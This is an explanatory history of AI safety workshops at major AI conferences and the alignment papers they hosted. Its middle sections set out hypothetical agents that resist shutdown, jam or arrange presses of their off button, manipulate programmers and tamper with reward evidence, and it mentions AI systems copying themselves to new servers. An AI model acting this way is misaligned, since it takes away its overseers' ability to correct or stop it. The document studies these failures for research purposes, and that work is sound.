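# AI safety workshops at the major AI conferences as an entry point for alignment papers, 2015 to 2026

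## How conference workshops review papers, and how that differs from a forum and a main track

AI safety workshops are one- or two-day meetings, attached to the large AI conferences, where researchers present work on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. From 2015 onwards, many papers on AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, received their first peer review at these workshops. Much of that work had started on internet forums, chiefly LessWrong and later the Alignment Forum, and at small institutes whose researchers posted there. Each workshop has its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. The host conference also runs a main track, a much larger selective programme whose papers appear in the conference proceedings, and most academics in the field give priority to the main track.

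### The five conferences

AAAI (the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) and IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) are the field's older, general conferences. They cover planning, logic and robotics as well as machine learning, in which programs learn from data. The other three concentrate on machine learning: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

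In computer science the main publication is usually a conference paper, whereas in most sciences it is a journal article and a conference talk is only a preview. Computer science conferences review full papers, reject most of them and publish the rest, and hiring committees value a main-track paper much as a biologist would value a journal article. The usual justification is speed. NeurIPS closed main-track submissions on 6 May 2026 and scheduled decisions for 24 September, about twenty weeks later, while a journal can easily take a year.

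The NeurIPS main track drew 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, accepted 5,290 of them (24.5%) and needed 20,518 reviewers, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Acceptance also matters outside the field. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China use accepted NeurIPS papers to track where the world's elite AI researchers work, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

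### From proposal to poster

Organisers must apply to the conference to hold a workshop before they can collect papers for it. In *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) invited applications from 21 April to 6 June for workshops on 11 to 13 December, and promised decisions by 11 July. They suggested that accepted workshops set a paper submission deadline of 29 August, and required organisers to notify all authors of decisions by 29 September.

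A NeurIPS workshop proposal has three pages on the topic and programme and two on the people involved. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask which invited speakers have already agreed, how the workshop differs from earlier ones and why it should happen now. They also ask for the names of the programme committee, who will review the papers. The committee should be large enough to give each paper three reviews without asking anyone to review more than three papers.

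Conference officials called workshop chairs then choose among the proposals, and competition has become stiff. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals, 454 of them valid, and accepted 102, about 22% of the valid ones, across its three sites in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. The chairs invited 1,021 people to review proposals and 353 agreed; each proposal had at least two reviewers. The chairs read the reviews, weigh one research area against another and decide the list together, rather than simply adding up the scores.

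ICLR (2026) followed a similar procedure, with 74 reviewers and at least three reviews per proposal. It accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals because its venue in Rio de Janeiro had no rooms for more. ICML used no outside reviewers. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report that they cut 247 proposals to about 70, grouped these by topic, reread them and argued over them on video calls until 44 remained. They say the last cuts reflected their "personal taste as scientists". ICML had received about 150 proposals the year before.

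Workshop organisers were far more likely to have a proposal accepted a few years ago. NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals in 2022, nearly three in five, including the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). A slot on the programme is therefore weaker evidence of the field's esteem in a year like 2022 than in a more selective year.

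After that, the organisers run the workshop largely on their own. They publicise a call for papers, collect submissions through OpenReview (a web platform that handles reviewing for most machine learning conferences), send them to the committee and make the decisions. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, with an author standing beside a printed sheet and explaining it to whoever stops. A few authors give talks, which share a day of seven to nine hours with invited speakers and panels.

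Worksh
ops review papers quickly, with NeurIPS workshops taking about a month. AAAI's *Workshops* lists a shorter timetable for the 2027 conference, with submissions due to organisers on 20 November and decisions due to authors on 2 December. In twelve days, a competent reader can judge whether a paper makes sense and belongs at the meeting, but can rarely check a long proof, let alone rerun an experiment.

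### Who reads the work, and what acceptance is worth

LessWrong is a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Almost anyone can publish a post of any length there within minutes, once a moderator has approved their first post. Readers vote posts up or down and argue about them in the comments, and votes from long-standing, well-rated users count for more. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and shares its software and many of its posts with LessWrong. Only members can post there directly, but members and moderators can also promote posts from LessWrong.

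Forum comments are a kind of review, and at their best they are better than conference reviews. A commenter who has spent years on the same problem may publicly criticize an argument in detail the evening it is posted, and the author can reply. But no one has to read the post, no one accepts or rejects it, and the people voting tend to share the author's premises. An argument that rests on an assumption common to the forum can therefore get a high score even if no one who doubts the assumption has read it.

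Two or three reviewers agree to read each workshop paper in full and comment on it in writing. Each workshop sets its own standards and format, so how much reviewers demand varies. For 2021, SafeAI, a safety workshop at AAAI, called for technical papers of six to eight pages and position papers of four to six, and would also consider one-page proposals for talks without a paper. Its review was single-blind, meaning reviewers knew who wrote each paper. NeuroAI, a workshop on neuroscience and AI at NeurIPS 2024, limited papers to five pages and required authors to remove their names.

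The main track has a more elaborate review process than a workshop. NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text, plus appendices, and hides authors and reviewers from each other. Authors see the reviews and write a reply. Reviewers then discuss the paper with the authors, and afterwards without them, under an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions and recommends a decision to someone more senior. However, the NeurIPS chairs admitted in their account of 2025 that growth had forced them to recruit less experienced people and had made decisions noisier, and that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors. Even so, main-track authors have a right of reply and a second tier of judges, neither of which the workshop guidance requires.

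Researchers count main-conference and workshop papers separately. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, MCML (2026), announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026 and split them into 94 from the main conference and 16 from workshops. Outsiders are less careful about the distinction. The headline of The Korea Times' *LG Uplus advances smartphone AI with breakthrough papers at top global conference* (2026) presents two workshop papers by a Korean telecoms company as conference papers, and only the body of the story mentions the workshop. In a biography or a grant report, "Accepted at NeurIPS" can refer to a main-conference paper or a workshop paper.

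### Archival and non-archival workshops

An archival workshop formally publishes its papers, and later conferences usually treat them as already published. Authors can still submit a paper from a non-archival workshop elsewhere. All NeurIPS workshops are non-archival. Their papers do not appear in the proceedings, and the organisers decide whether to post them online.

NeurIPS lets authors submit a paper to both its main track and a non-archival workshop. Main-track reviewers treat any archival submission by an overlapping group of authors as prior work, however, and may reject a paper that adds too little to it. A reviewer who recognises a submission from a workshop must not say so, because that would reveal who wrote it. EAAI, a symposium on AI education linked to AAAI, also exempts "workshops without archival proceedings" from its ban on double submission.

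Fewer papers are meant to move from main conferences to workshops than the other way. Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers to exclude work that a machine learning conference has already published or that is in that year's main NeurIPS programme. The rules differ in language research. NAACL (the North American computational linguistics conference) expects its workshops to produce formal proceedings and forbids them to publish work that has appeared or will appear elsewhere, though they may also accept non-archival submissions.

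A main-track acceptance that follows a workshop acceptance may have nothing to do with the workshop's reviews, because the longer version may have been submitted months before the workshop's reviewers saw the paper. In 2026 an author could send a paper to the NeurIPS main track in May, send a version of it to a workshop in late August, and hear from both within days in September. In 2024 NeuroAI's organisers encouraged short versions of papers then under review at the main conference.

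CEUR-WS, where SafeAI published, does not fit neatly into either category. It is a free online series of proceedings that operates under RWTH Aachen University in Germany and has an ISSN, the serial number that libraries use for periodicals. Its team says it concentrates on workshops because computer scientists tend to present new results there first. CEUR-WS never edits papers after a volume is published, and it rarely removes them. It lists missing rights from the authors, plagiarism and unacceptable use of generative AI as grounds for removal.

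The organisers of SafeAI 2021 told authors that the series was "archival" only in the sense that "a paper cannot be removed once it's published". They likened it to arXiv, the public server where researchers post papers without peer review, and they let authors keep accepted papers out of the proceedings.

The comparison is partly right, since both places keep papers more or less permanently and leave copyright with the authors. But SafeAI's committee had reviewed every paper, and CEUR-WS (2026) requires review by a committee of well-known international scholars before publication. A main-track chair could reasonably have argued that a SafeAI paper was a prior publication, because a committee had approved it and it appeared in a numbered volume. "Archival" conflates permanence with formal publication, and CEUR-WS clearly offers permanence, but whether it counts as formal publication is open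 to dispute.

The opt-out let authors settle that dispute for themselves. They could stay in if they wanted a permanent citation, or leave to remove any doubt about submitting to a main track. The published volumes may therefore be missing some of the more ambitious papers, so counting from them could understate how many SafeAI papers went further.

### What a workshop offers a forum author, and why the organisers' names matter

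Workshops appeal to researchers who have so far posted their ideas only on a forum, first of all because they suit that kind of work. Zamzmi and colleagues credit the better workshops with helping to "crystallize common problems", comparing rival frameworks and working out which questions a subfield most needs to answer. Forum posts on alignment try to do much the same. The NeurIPS main track has a category for risky new ideas, but authors are asked for preliminary results and warned to expect a high bar. A paper that mainly defines a problem, with little or no experiment, fits better in a workshop.

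Submitting to a workshop also has little downside. An idea that has been posted publicly can still be submitted to the main track later, because NeurIPS allows non-anonymous versions on personal websites and social media as long as authors do not advertise them aggressively during review. The author gets written comments from people who may never have visited the forum, and an entry in an academic programme that others can cite, though the entry is firmer with CEUR-WS than at NeurIPS. The author also gets some hours in a room with academics who would not have clicked on the post, though the value of that time depends on who comes.

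A workshop must first have its proposal accepted, which depends partly on the organisers' standing. NeurIPS's reviewers assess the quality of the organisers and speakers as well as the science. Neu and Paquette rejected ICML proposals that said too little about the organisers' background to judge whether the team could run the event, and those without confirmation from nearly all their speakers. Zamzmi and colleagues encourage junior researchers to take part but prefer a team with some experience of running a complex event. A doctoral student known mainly for forum posts can join such a team, but would find it much harder to lead one made up entirely of people with similar backgrounds, if only because established speakers accept invitations more readily from someone they know.

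SafeAI 2021 had a persuasive list of organisers. Seven of the eight came from universities, the French research institute CEA LIST and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The eighth, Richard Mallah, worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe).

Conference chairs choose the organisers, and the organisers choose the reviewers and decide which subjects are in scope. A senior organiser who thinks a problem from a forum is worth discussing can therefore include it without having to convince main-track reviewers. This could also let a small circle approve its own papers. NeurIPS now tries to prevent that by barring organisers from giving talks at their own workshop, assessing submissions from their own institution, or submitting papers to the workshop. The ban on submitting papers also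 applies to their doctoral students and postdocs. These are the rules for 2026, and those for workshops in 2015 may not have been as strict.

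## 2015 to 2017: alignment papers at the AAAI workshops on AI and ethics

AAAI's January 2015 conference in Austin, Texas, included 16 workshops (*Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series*, 2015), one of them on AI and ethics. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW in Australia, edited its papers. He then chaired two successors called AI, Ethics and Society, in Phoenix in February 2016 and in San Francisco in February 2017. AAAI Press published the papers from all three workshops as numbered technical reports, including Walsh's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop* (2015) and *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers from the 2017 AAAI Workshop* (2017). This gave authors who presented there a more formal publication than a NeurIPS workshop offers.

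### Who wrote the alignment papers

Much of the programme was about more familiar ethical questions, such as how to check that a robot behaves ethically, the subject of *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015). At least three papers in 2015 concerned alignment. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, dealt with agents that have a motive to steer how people set the agents' values. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) dealt with agents that tamper with the source of their own rewards. Armstrong wrote the third paper, *Corrigibility*, with three researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded.

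The 2016 volume, *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers from the 2016 AAAI Workshop*, edited by Bonet, Koenig and colleagues (2016), contains eleven papers, three of them directly about alignment. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a safer way for an AI to choose actions. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalised the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Kaj Sotala asked what a machine that learns human values should take those values to be. Two more papers could also be counted, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison's on teaching values through stories and Roman Yampolskiy's classification of the ways AI could become dangerous. The rest covered topics ranging from relationships between people and robots to teaching ethics with the story "The Machine Stops".

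The seven editors were established academics, and none of them worked at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Only some of them shared the alignment authors' worries. Stuart Russell of Berkeley clearly did. Walsh gave a talk that year on why the technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, may never happen. Yampolskiy gave a talk on dangerous AI in the same session.

Alignment researchers were much more visible in the afternoon, through talks rather than reviewed papers. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute arranged about a dozen short talks by holders of the institute's AI safety grants, which Elon Musk had funded with $10 million (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, 2016). The schedule in the institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists Percy Liang on predicting when AI systems will fail, followed directly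 by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on aligning superintelligence with human interests and Paul Christiano on human oversight. Speaking to that audience may have helped MIRI's researchers more than the reviews did.

In 2017, AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* had ten contributed talks, none by the MIRI researchers who had contributed in the previous two years. Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell gave a talk called "The Off Switch", and the closing panel was titled "Value Alignment: what and how?" Academics who didn't need a workshop to establish themselves were now discussing a problem close to the one in "Corrigibility".

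### The shutdown button

MIRI released the paper in October 2014, three months before the workshop, in a post titled *New paper: "Corrigibility"*, and called corrigibility "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". The idea therefore did not originate at the workshop, though the workshop's reviewers may have improved the text.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from an agent that maximises expected utility. Its utility function gives every outcome a score, and it picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. If the programmers make a mistake in the function and want to replace it, the agent will normally resist, because a future in which it no longer pursues its present goal scores badly by that goal. Even if the agent understands that the programmers meant something else, the scores stay the same.

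A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them do so. It does not manipulate or deceive them, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also makes sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible.

Soares and colleagues object to getting this behaviour by adding penalties for deception, for blocking the off switch and so on. They argue that the agent would still have the underlying motive, and would search for ways of misleading people that fell outside the programmers' definition of deception. They consider it a mistake to run such a search at all, even if everyone expects it to fail, and want an agent that never has the motive.

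To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they study a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have a utility function N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine N and S into a single function U that meets five conditions:

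1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximises N.

Scoring the outcome by N if nobody presses the button and by S if somebody does can give the agent a reason to jam the button. In an invented example, normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. An agent that leaves the button alone has an expected score of 6. Suppose jamming the button reduces the value of normal operation to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. Jamming it then gives an expected score of 0.9 × 9 +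 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent does it.

Making shutdown more attractive can give the agent a reason to cause it. If shutdown is worth 30, an agent that leaves the button alone expects 20. If it can give up 1 to frighten the programmers, and so raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, it expects 27.9. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will give up some value to prevent a press if shutdown is worth little enough, and to cause one if shutdown is worth enough. They regard the second failure as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

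### Utility indifference

An agent that valued the two cases equally would have no reason to push for either. The idea came from a co-author's earlier report, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). *Utility indifference* describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed tying the explosives to a chance event, ideally a quantum measurement, and adjusting the AI's utility function so that the AI valued worlds where the event happened exactly as much, on average, as worlds where it did not. The AI would then have no reason to interfere with the explosives, even if it turned against people.

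The 2015 paper applies a variation on this to the button. For each first action a, the combined function is:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a), if somebody presses it

The compensating term f(a) is the difference between what the agent can expect in the two cases:

f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

Here E[N | no press; a] means the expected value of N if the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button. With the same numbers as before, f is 10 − 2 = 8. The agent gets 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 + 8 = 10 if somebody does.

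The compensation term removes the incentive to manipulate because it depends on the agent's action. Jamming the button lowers the value of normal operation from 10 to 9, so the compensation falls from 8 to 7. The agent then gets 9 whether or not anyone presses the button, which is worse than the 10 it would get by leaving the button alone. Fixed compensation of 8 would not always remove the incentive. If the agent won the lottery, continuing to operate would be worth far more than the 10 it would get from shutdown (2 + 8), and it would again want to protect itself from being shut down.

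Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not accept any loss in N, however small, to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because f is constant by then and the agent's best second action is whichever one S ranks highest. The first condition holds, and so does the fifth, at least on a literal reading.

### Why the authors judged it insufficient

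The construction fails the fourth condition completely. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a building project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. To continue the invented example, suppose that making the machines stop when someone presses the agent's button reduces the agent's utility by 0.1. An agent that does this gets 9.9 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, an orderly shutdown is worth 2 and the compensation is 7.9, so the total is again 9.9.

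An agent that skips the work gets 10 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the agent stops but the cranes keep moving, and that outcome might score −1,000 under S. The compensation then rises to 1,010, so the total is still 10. The agent therefore skips the work, however small the saving and however bad the accident.

LessWrong's reference page *Utility indifference* now describes a version of the method as flawed, based on an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and expresses distrust of any formula with a minus sign in front of a utility function. The building site example shows one reason: the formula subtracts the value of shutdown, so the agent expects more compensation the worse a shutdown would go.

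A stranger failure is that the compensation can lead the agent to have its own button pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The compensation is calculated from the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 and builds it, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

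In a more realistic setting, this agent would take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown after every disappointing result. If it could not reach the button, it might commit to destructive acts after bad news so that people would press it. It would also have an incentive to remove anything that might lead people to press the button after good news, including the programmers' inclination to press it.

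Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. The agent goes wrong because it averages over the cases in which nobody presses the button. It could instead evaluate each case by what would have happened if nobody had pressed it, so a coin that landed tails would still be worth 0. They left the details to later work.

They were less hopeful about the building site. Their fifth condition, taken strictly, makes the agent behave exactly like an N-maximiser until someone presses the button, and an N-maximiser would never use any resources to preserve its ability to shut down. The fourth condition therefore conflicts with the fifth, and someone has to decide how much the agent should spend on preserving that ability. There should be a limit, because otherwise the agent might use up enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

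Even with a perfect way to combine the agent's normal utility function with its shutdown function, S, someone would still have to specify S. An agent running a building site might endanger people nearby if it dropped the controls at once, but if it had to take down everything it had started, parts of it would need to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues conclude that the shutdown problem is "wide-open" and that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation altogether.

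The paper suited a workshop's quick review because a reviewer could check its short theorems in an afternoon. It is much harder to judge whether agents like these are a good model of the systems people will build.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's 2016 paper takes a different approach to mistaken goals by making the agent try less hard. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, whose utility function leaves out the harm of a crash. A maximiser looks for the highest-scoring action, which may well be one that makes money by causing a crash.

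A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability and picks at random from what is left. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

The safety guarantee follows in two steps. Cutting the list down to a fraction q and rescaling the rest can multiply the probability of any one action by at most 1/q. The expected cost is a sum of probabilities times costs, so for any cost that is never negative:

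expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The bound holds for costs that nobody has thought of or written down, which is its great attraction.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 actions a human trader might take causes a crash that costs 1,000,000. Imitating the trader has an expected cost of 100. Even if the crash ranks highest, the expected cost is at most 1,000 with q at 0.1 and at most 10,000 with q at 0.01, whereas a maximiser would choose the crash every time and cost 1,000,000. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the stated goal.

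The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is reasonably safe. If the trader's ordinary habits are ruinous, limiting the harm to ten times as much offers no protection. Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly when they make decisions repeatedly. With q at 0.1, each step can become up to 10 times likelier, so a harmful plan that takes three unusual steps could become 1,000 times likelier than it would be for the trader. A standard objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might hand their task over to a maximiser. Quantilizers are less open to this objection, because they will rarely do so if people hardly ever would.

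In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey worked out when the method is worth using. Quantilization gives the best guarantee if the effects that the utility function misses can only make an action worse. If those effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guaranteed minimum performance. Carey thought quantilization was one of the best innovations in AI safety and said that the field had given it little attention. He considered experiments the next step, and researchers presented one at the ICLR safety workshop that May.

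Taylor had already published the idea before the workshop. LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* lists a post by her on the cost bound, with three comments, from 28 September 2015, four and a half months before the meeting in Phoenix. Acceptance gave her a talk to an academic audience and a paper that people could cite. This brought the result more readers, although Carey's complaint suggests it did not lead to much work.

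### What became of the shutdown problem

"Corrigibility," by Soares and colleagues, seems to have remained a workshop paper. The Future of Humanity Institute's publications page lists its venue as the AAAI workshops, and philosophers still cite the 2015 version. They would probably cite a main-track version if one had replaced it. The paper's influence came through other people's work on the problem.

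Armstrong continued to work on indifference, and in 2016 he and Laurent Orseau developed a variant called interruptibility for agents that make many decisions in sequence, whereas the 2015 toy model allows only two. Later formal work has largely supported the paper's conclusion. Indifference removes the agent's motive to control the button, but it gives the agent no reason to maintain the shutdown equipment or to make sure that it has received the right instruction.

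Dragan, Abbeel and Russell's talk at the 2017 workshop took a rival approach, which makes the machine uncertain about what people want. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine can take that as evidence that it was about to do something wrong, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. Soares and colleagues had already argued in 2015 that uncertainty was not enough. They described an agent instructed to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

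Their objection is sound but limited. The agent is uncertain about which drug satisfies people but quite certain that satisfaction is the goal, so it learns nothing useful from protests about the drugging. The objection applies only when the range of uncertainty is wrong, and defenders of the approach can reply that a machine would heed the protests if it took seriously the possibility that satisfaction was the wrong goal. The two sides disagree about whether programmers can be relied on to include the right possibilities, which a theorem about shutdown buttons can't settle.

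Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead gives up the third condition and proposes building AI that wants to be shut down. If such a system can reach its own off-button, it will press it, and if it ever learns to escape human control, it will use that ability to shut down rather than to harm anyone. The agent in the earlier example for which shutdown is worth 30 is a system of this kind. The worry in 2015 was that it would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, which is most convincing where the agent can press the button without help, since it then has no need to threaten anyone.

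Other philosophers have extended the 2015 theorems in the hope of interesting decision theorists in the shutdown problem. By 2025 they could point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to new servers. The usual first proposals were to train agents always to do what people want or, failing that, to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The second is close to the approach that Soares and colleagues rejected, in which an agent with a reason to resist shutdown also has a reason not to. But trained systems may not be utility maximisers of the kind Soares and colleagues modelled, so their argument does not rule out this proposal.

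### The start of AIES

A year after the third workshop, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) started a full conference, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). It first met in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018, just before that year's AAAI conference, and accepted 61 of 162 submissions (38%), according to the *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019).

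The evidence that the workshops grew into the conference is circumstantial. The conference's name, timing and connection with AAAI all suggest it, and the programme guide from AAAI/ACM (2018) lists the Future of Life Institute, which had supplied the afternoon talks in 2016, among the sponsors. But in their preface to the 2019 proceedings, the organisers credit AAAI and ACM with creating the conference and do not mention the workshops. According to the call for papers for AAAI/ACM's *2nd Annual Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society* (2018), the conference was started because AI's growing effect on society raised questions that no single discipline could answer. The workshops probably showed AAAI that there was an audience, but it might well have started the conference without them.

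Alignment was a modest part of AIES. The 2019 call for papers listed value alignment first among its concerns, followed by safety and security, and Dragan gave an invited talk on specifying an AI's objectives as a joint task for people and machines. Session themes that year included algorithmic fairness, autonomous weapons, rights, and AI for social good. AIES offered papers like "Corrigibility" formal peer review at a conference that welcomed philosophers, though most of the audience had come to discuss other topics.

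## 2016 to 2017: reliability and alignment workshops at ICML and NIPS

Safety research also had a workshop at ICML and NIPS, where far more machine learning researchers would see it than at an ethics meeting. "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" met at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016 and at ICML again on 11 August 2017. Three of its organisers then helped start a workshop with a bolder title, "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", which met at NIPS on 9 December 2017.

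### Who organised them

Jacob Steinhardt's call for papers for the first meeting (*CfP*, 2016) listed six organisers: Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. MIRI, the institute behind "Corrigibility", was therefore helping to run a workshop as well as writing papers for workshops.

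By December, Dietterich and both MIRI researchers had left the team. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined Steinhardt, Liang and Weller for the NIPS meeting. Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Weller ran the 2017 ICML meeting with Smitha Milli of Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud organised Aligned AI with Anca Dragan of Berkeley and David Krueger of Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

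Two doctoral students, Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell, seem to have led these workshops, so "senior-organised" is only half right. Steinhardt sent out both calls in 2016 and opened the NIPS meeting, and Hadfield-Menell opened Aligned AI. Hadfield-Menell was still finishing his doctorate in June 2021, advised by Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). Krueger was probably junior too, since he worked on Leike, Krueger and colleagues' *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) as an intern at DeepMind.

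Liang, Weller, Duvenaud and Dragan gave the organising teams credibility, though Weller seems to have been the only organiser at ICML in 2017 with an established post. The student organisers were insiders from leading machine learning groups, and Hadfield-Menell organised Aligned AI with one of his own advisers.

The organisers also had more freedom than NeurIPS now allows. Hadfield-Menell co-authored a poster at the NIPS 2016 workshop he was helping to run. Its lead author, Milli, became an organiser the next year. For the 2017 ICML meeting, Weller's *CfP* (2017) limited papers to four pages and described the review as "not blind". The organisers allowed two weeks between the final deadline and the decisions.

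### From "reliable" to "aligned"

The first call for papers named three subjects. Robustness meant coping with unfamiliar inputs, including ones an adversary had chosen. Adaptation meant adjusting to changes in the environment, and monitoring meant letting people follow what a system was doing and step in. An engineer working on self-driving cars could have endorsed all three, but Steinhardt also hinted at wider concerns. He wanted systems that were "robust and beneficial in the long run" and asked how an agent should act if it was unsure of its own objective.

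For NIPS 2016, Steinhardt added awareness (a system's ability to recognise when its predictions are no longer reliable) and value learning (how to make a system reflect its users' values). The summary on the NeurIPS page, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring, but not value learning.

The 2017 call for papers for ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* workshop had sections on "Value Alignment" and "Reward Hacking", in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. Neither term appears in the workshop's shorter abstract on the ICML site. The organisers may have been short of space, but in both years anyone who read only the conference's page would have missed the part closest to alignment.

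In 2017, the organisers renamed the 2016 topic "Value Learning" to "Value Alignment" but kept its questions word for word.

In December, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues held the workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the agent's objectives rather than its inputs, and noted that agents often "hack" the reward function they are given. They set three challenges: learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality and information of both machines and people. Adversarial data, misspecified models and changes between training and use had made up most of the earlier workshop's agenda, and now fell under just one of these challenges, reliability.

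### Twenty-nine papers in Barcelona

The sponsors of the NIPS 2016 workshop were the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-maker), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER reports that the workshop featured 29 papers "in AI safety" and encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on the subject. CSER also says that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue".

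CSER was using "AI safety" broadly. The schedule from NIPS (2016) includes talks on a debugger for Google's TensorFlow software, rules for running machine learning in production, and a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Dragan's "Learning Reliable Objectives" was the talk closest to alignment. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, picked out three of the workshop's 29 papers as relevant to long-term safety (Krakovna, 2016). She was choosing highlights, so she may have left out other relevant papers, but alignment was probably a small part of the programme.

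One of her three was Milli's poster, written with Hadfield-Menell and Russell, on the harm that can come from making a robot too obedient. Another, by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, was about agents that learn to avoid a catastrophe, gradually forget it because they no longer encounter it, and then repeat the mistake. To prevent this, Lipton's team added a second model that estimates how likely a situation is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps. The third came most directly from the forums.

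### Influencing the reward you are meant to learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the programmer normally writes the reward function, the rule that determines the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward function by watching what people do. In "Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning", Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that does both at once. Such an agent is already trying to earn reward while it learns what the reward is, so it may have a reason to tamper with the evidence. Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, lists Armstrong and Leike at both DeepMind and Oxford.

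Armstrong had raised the problem on the Alignment Forum's predecessor that September, two days after Steinhardt's call went out. In the discussion under his *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), he describes a robot that does not know whether someone wants a delivery at home or at the office. Delivering to the office takes more energy, which lowers the robot's reward. If its programmers have defined "wants home delivery" as "says home delivery when asked", the robot will, if it can, force the person to say "home delivery".

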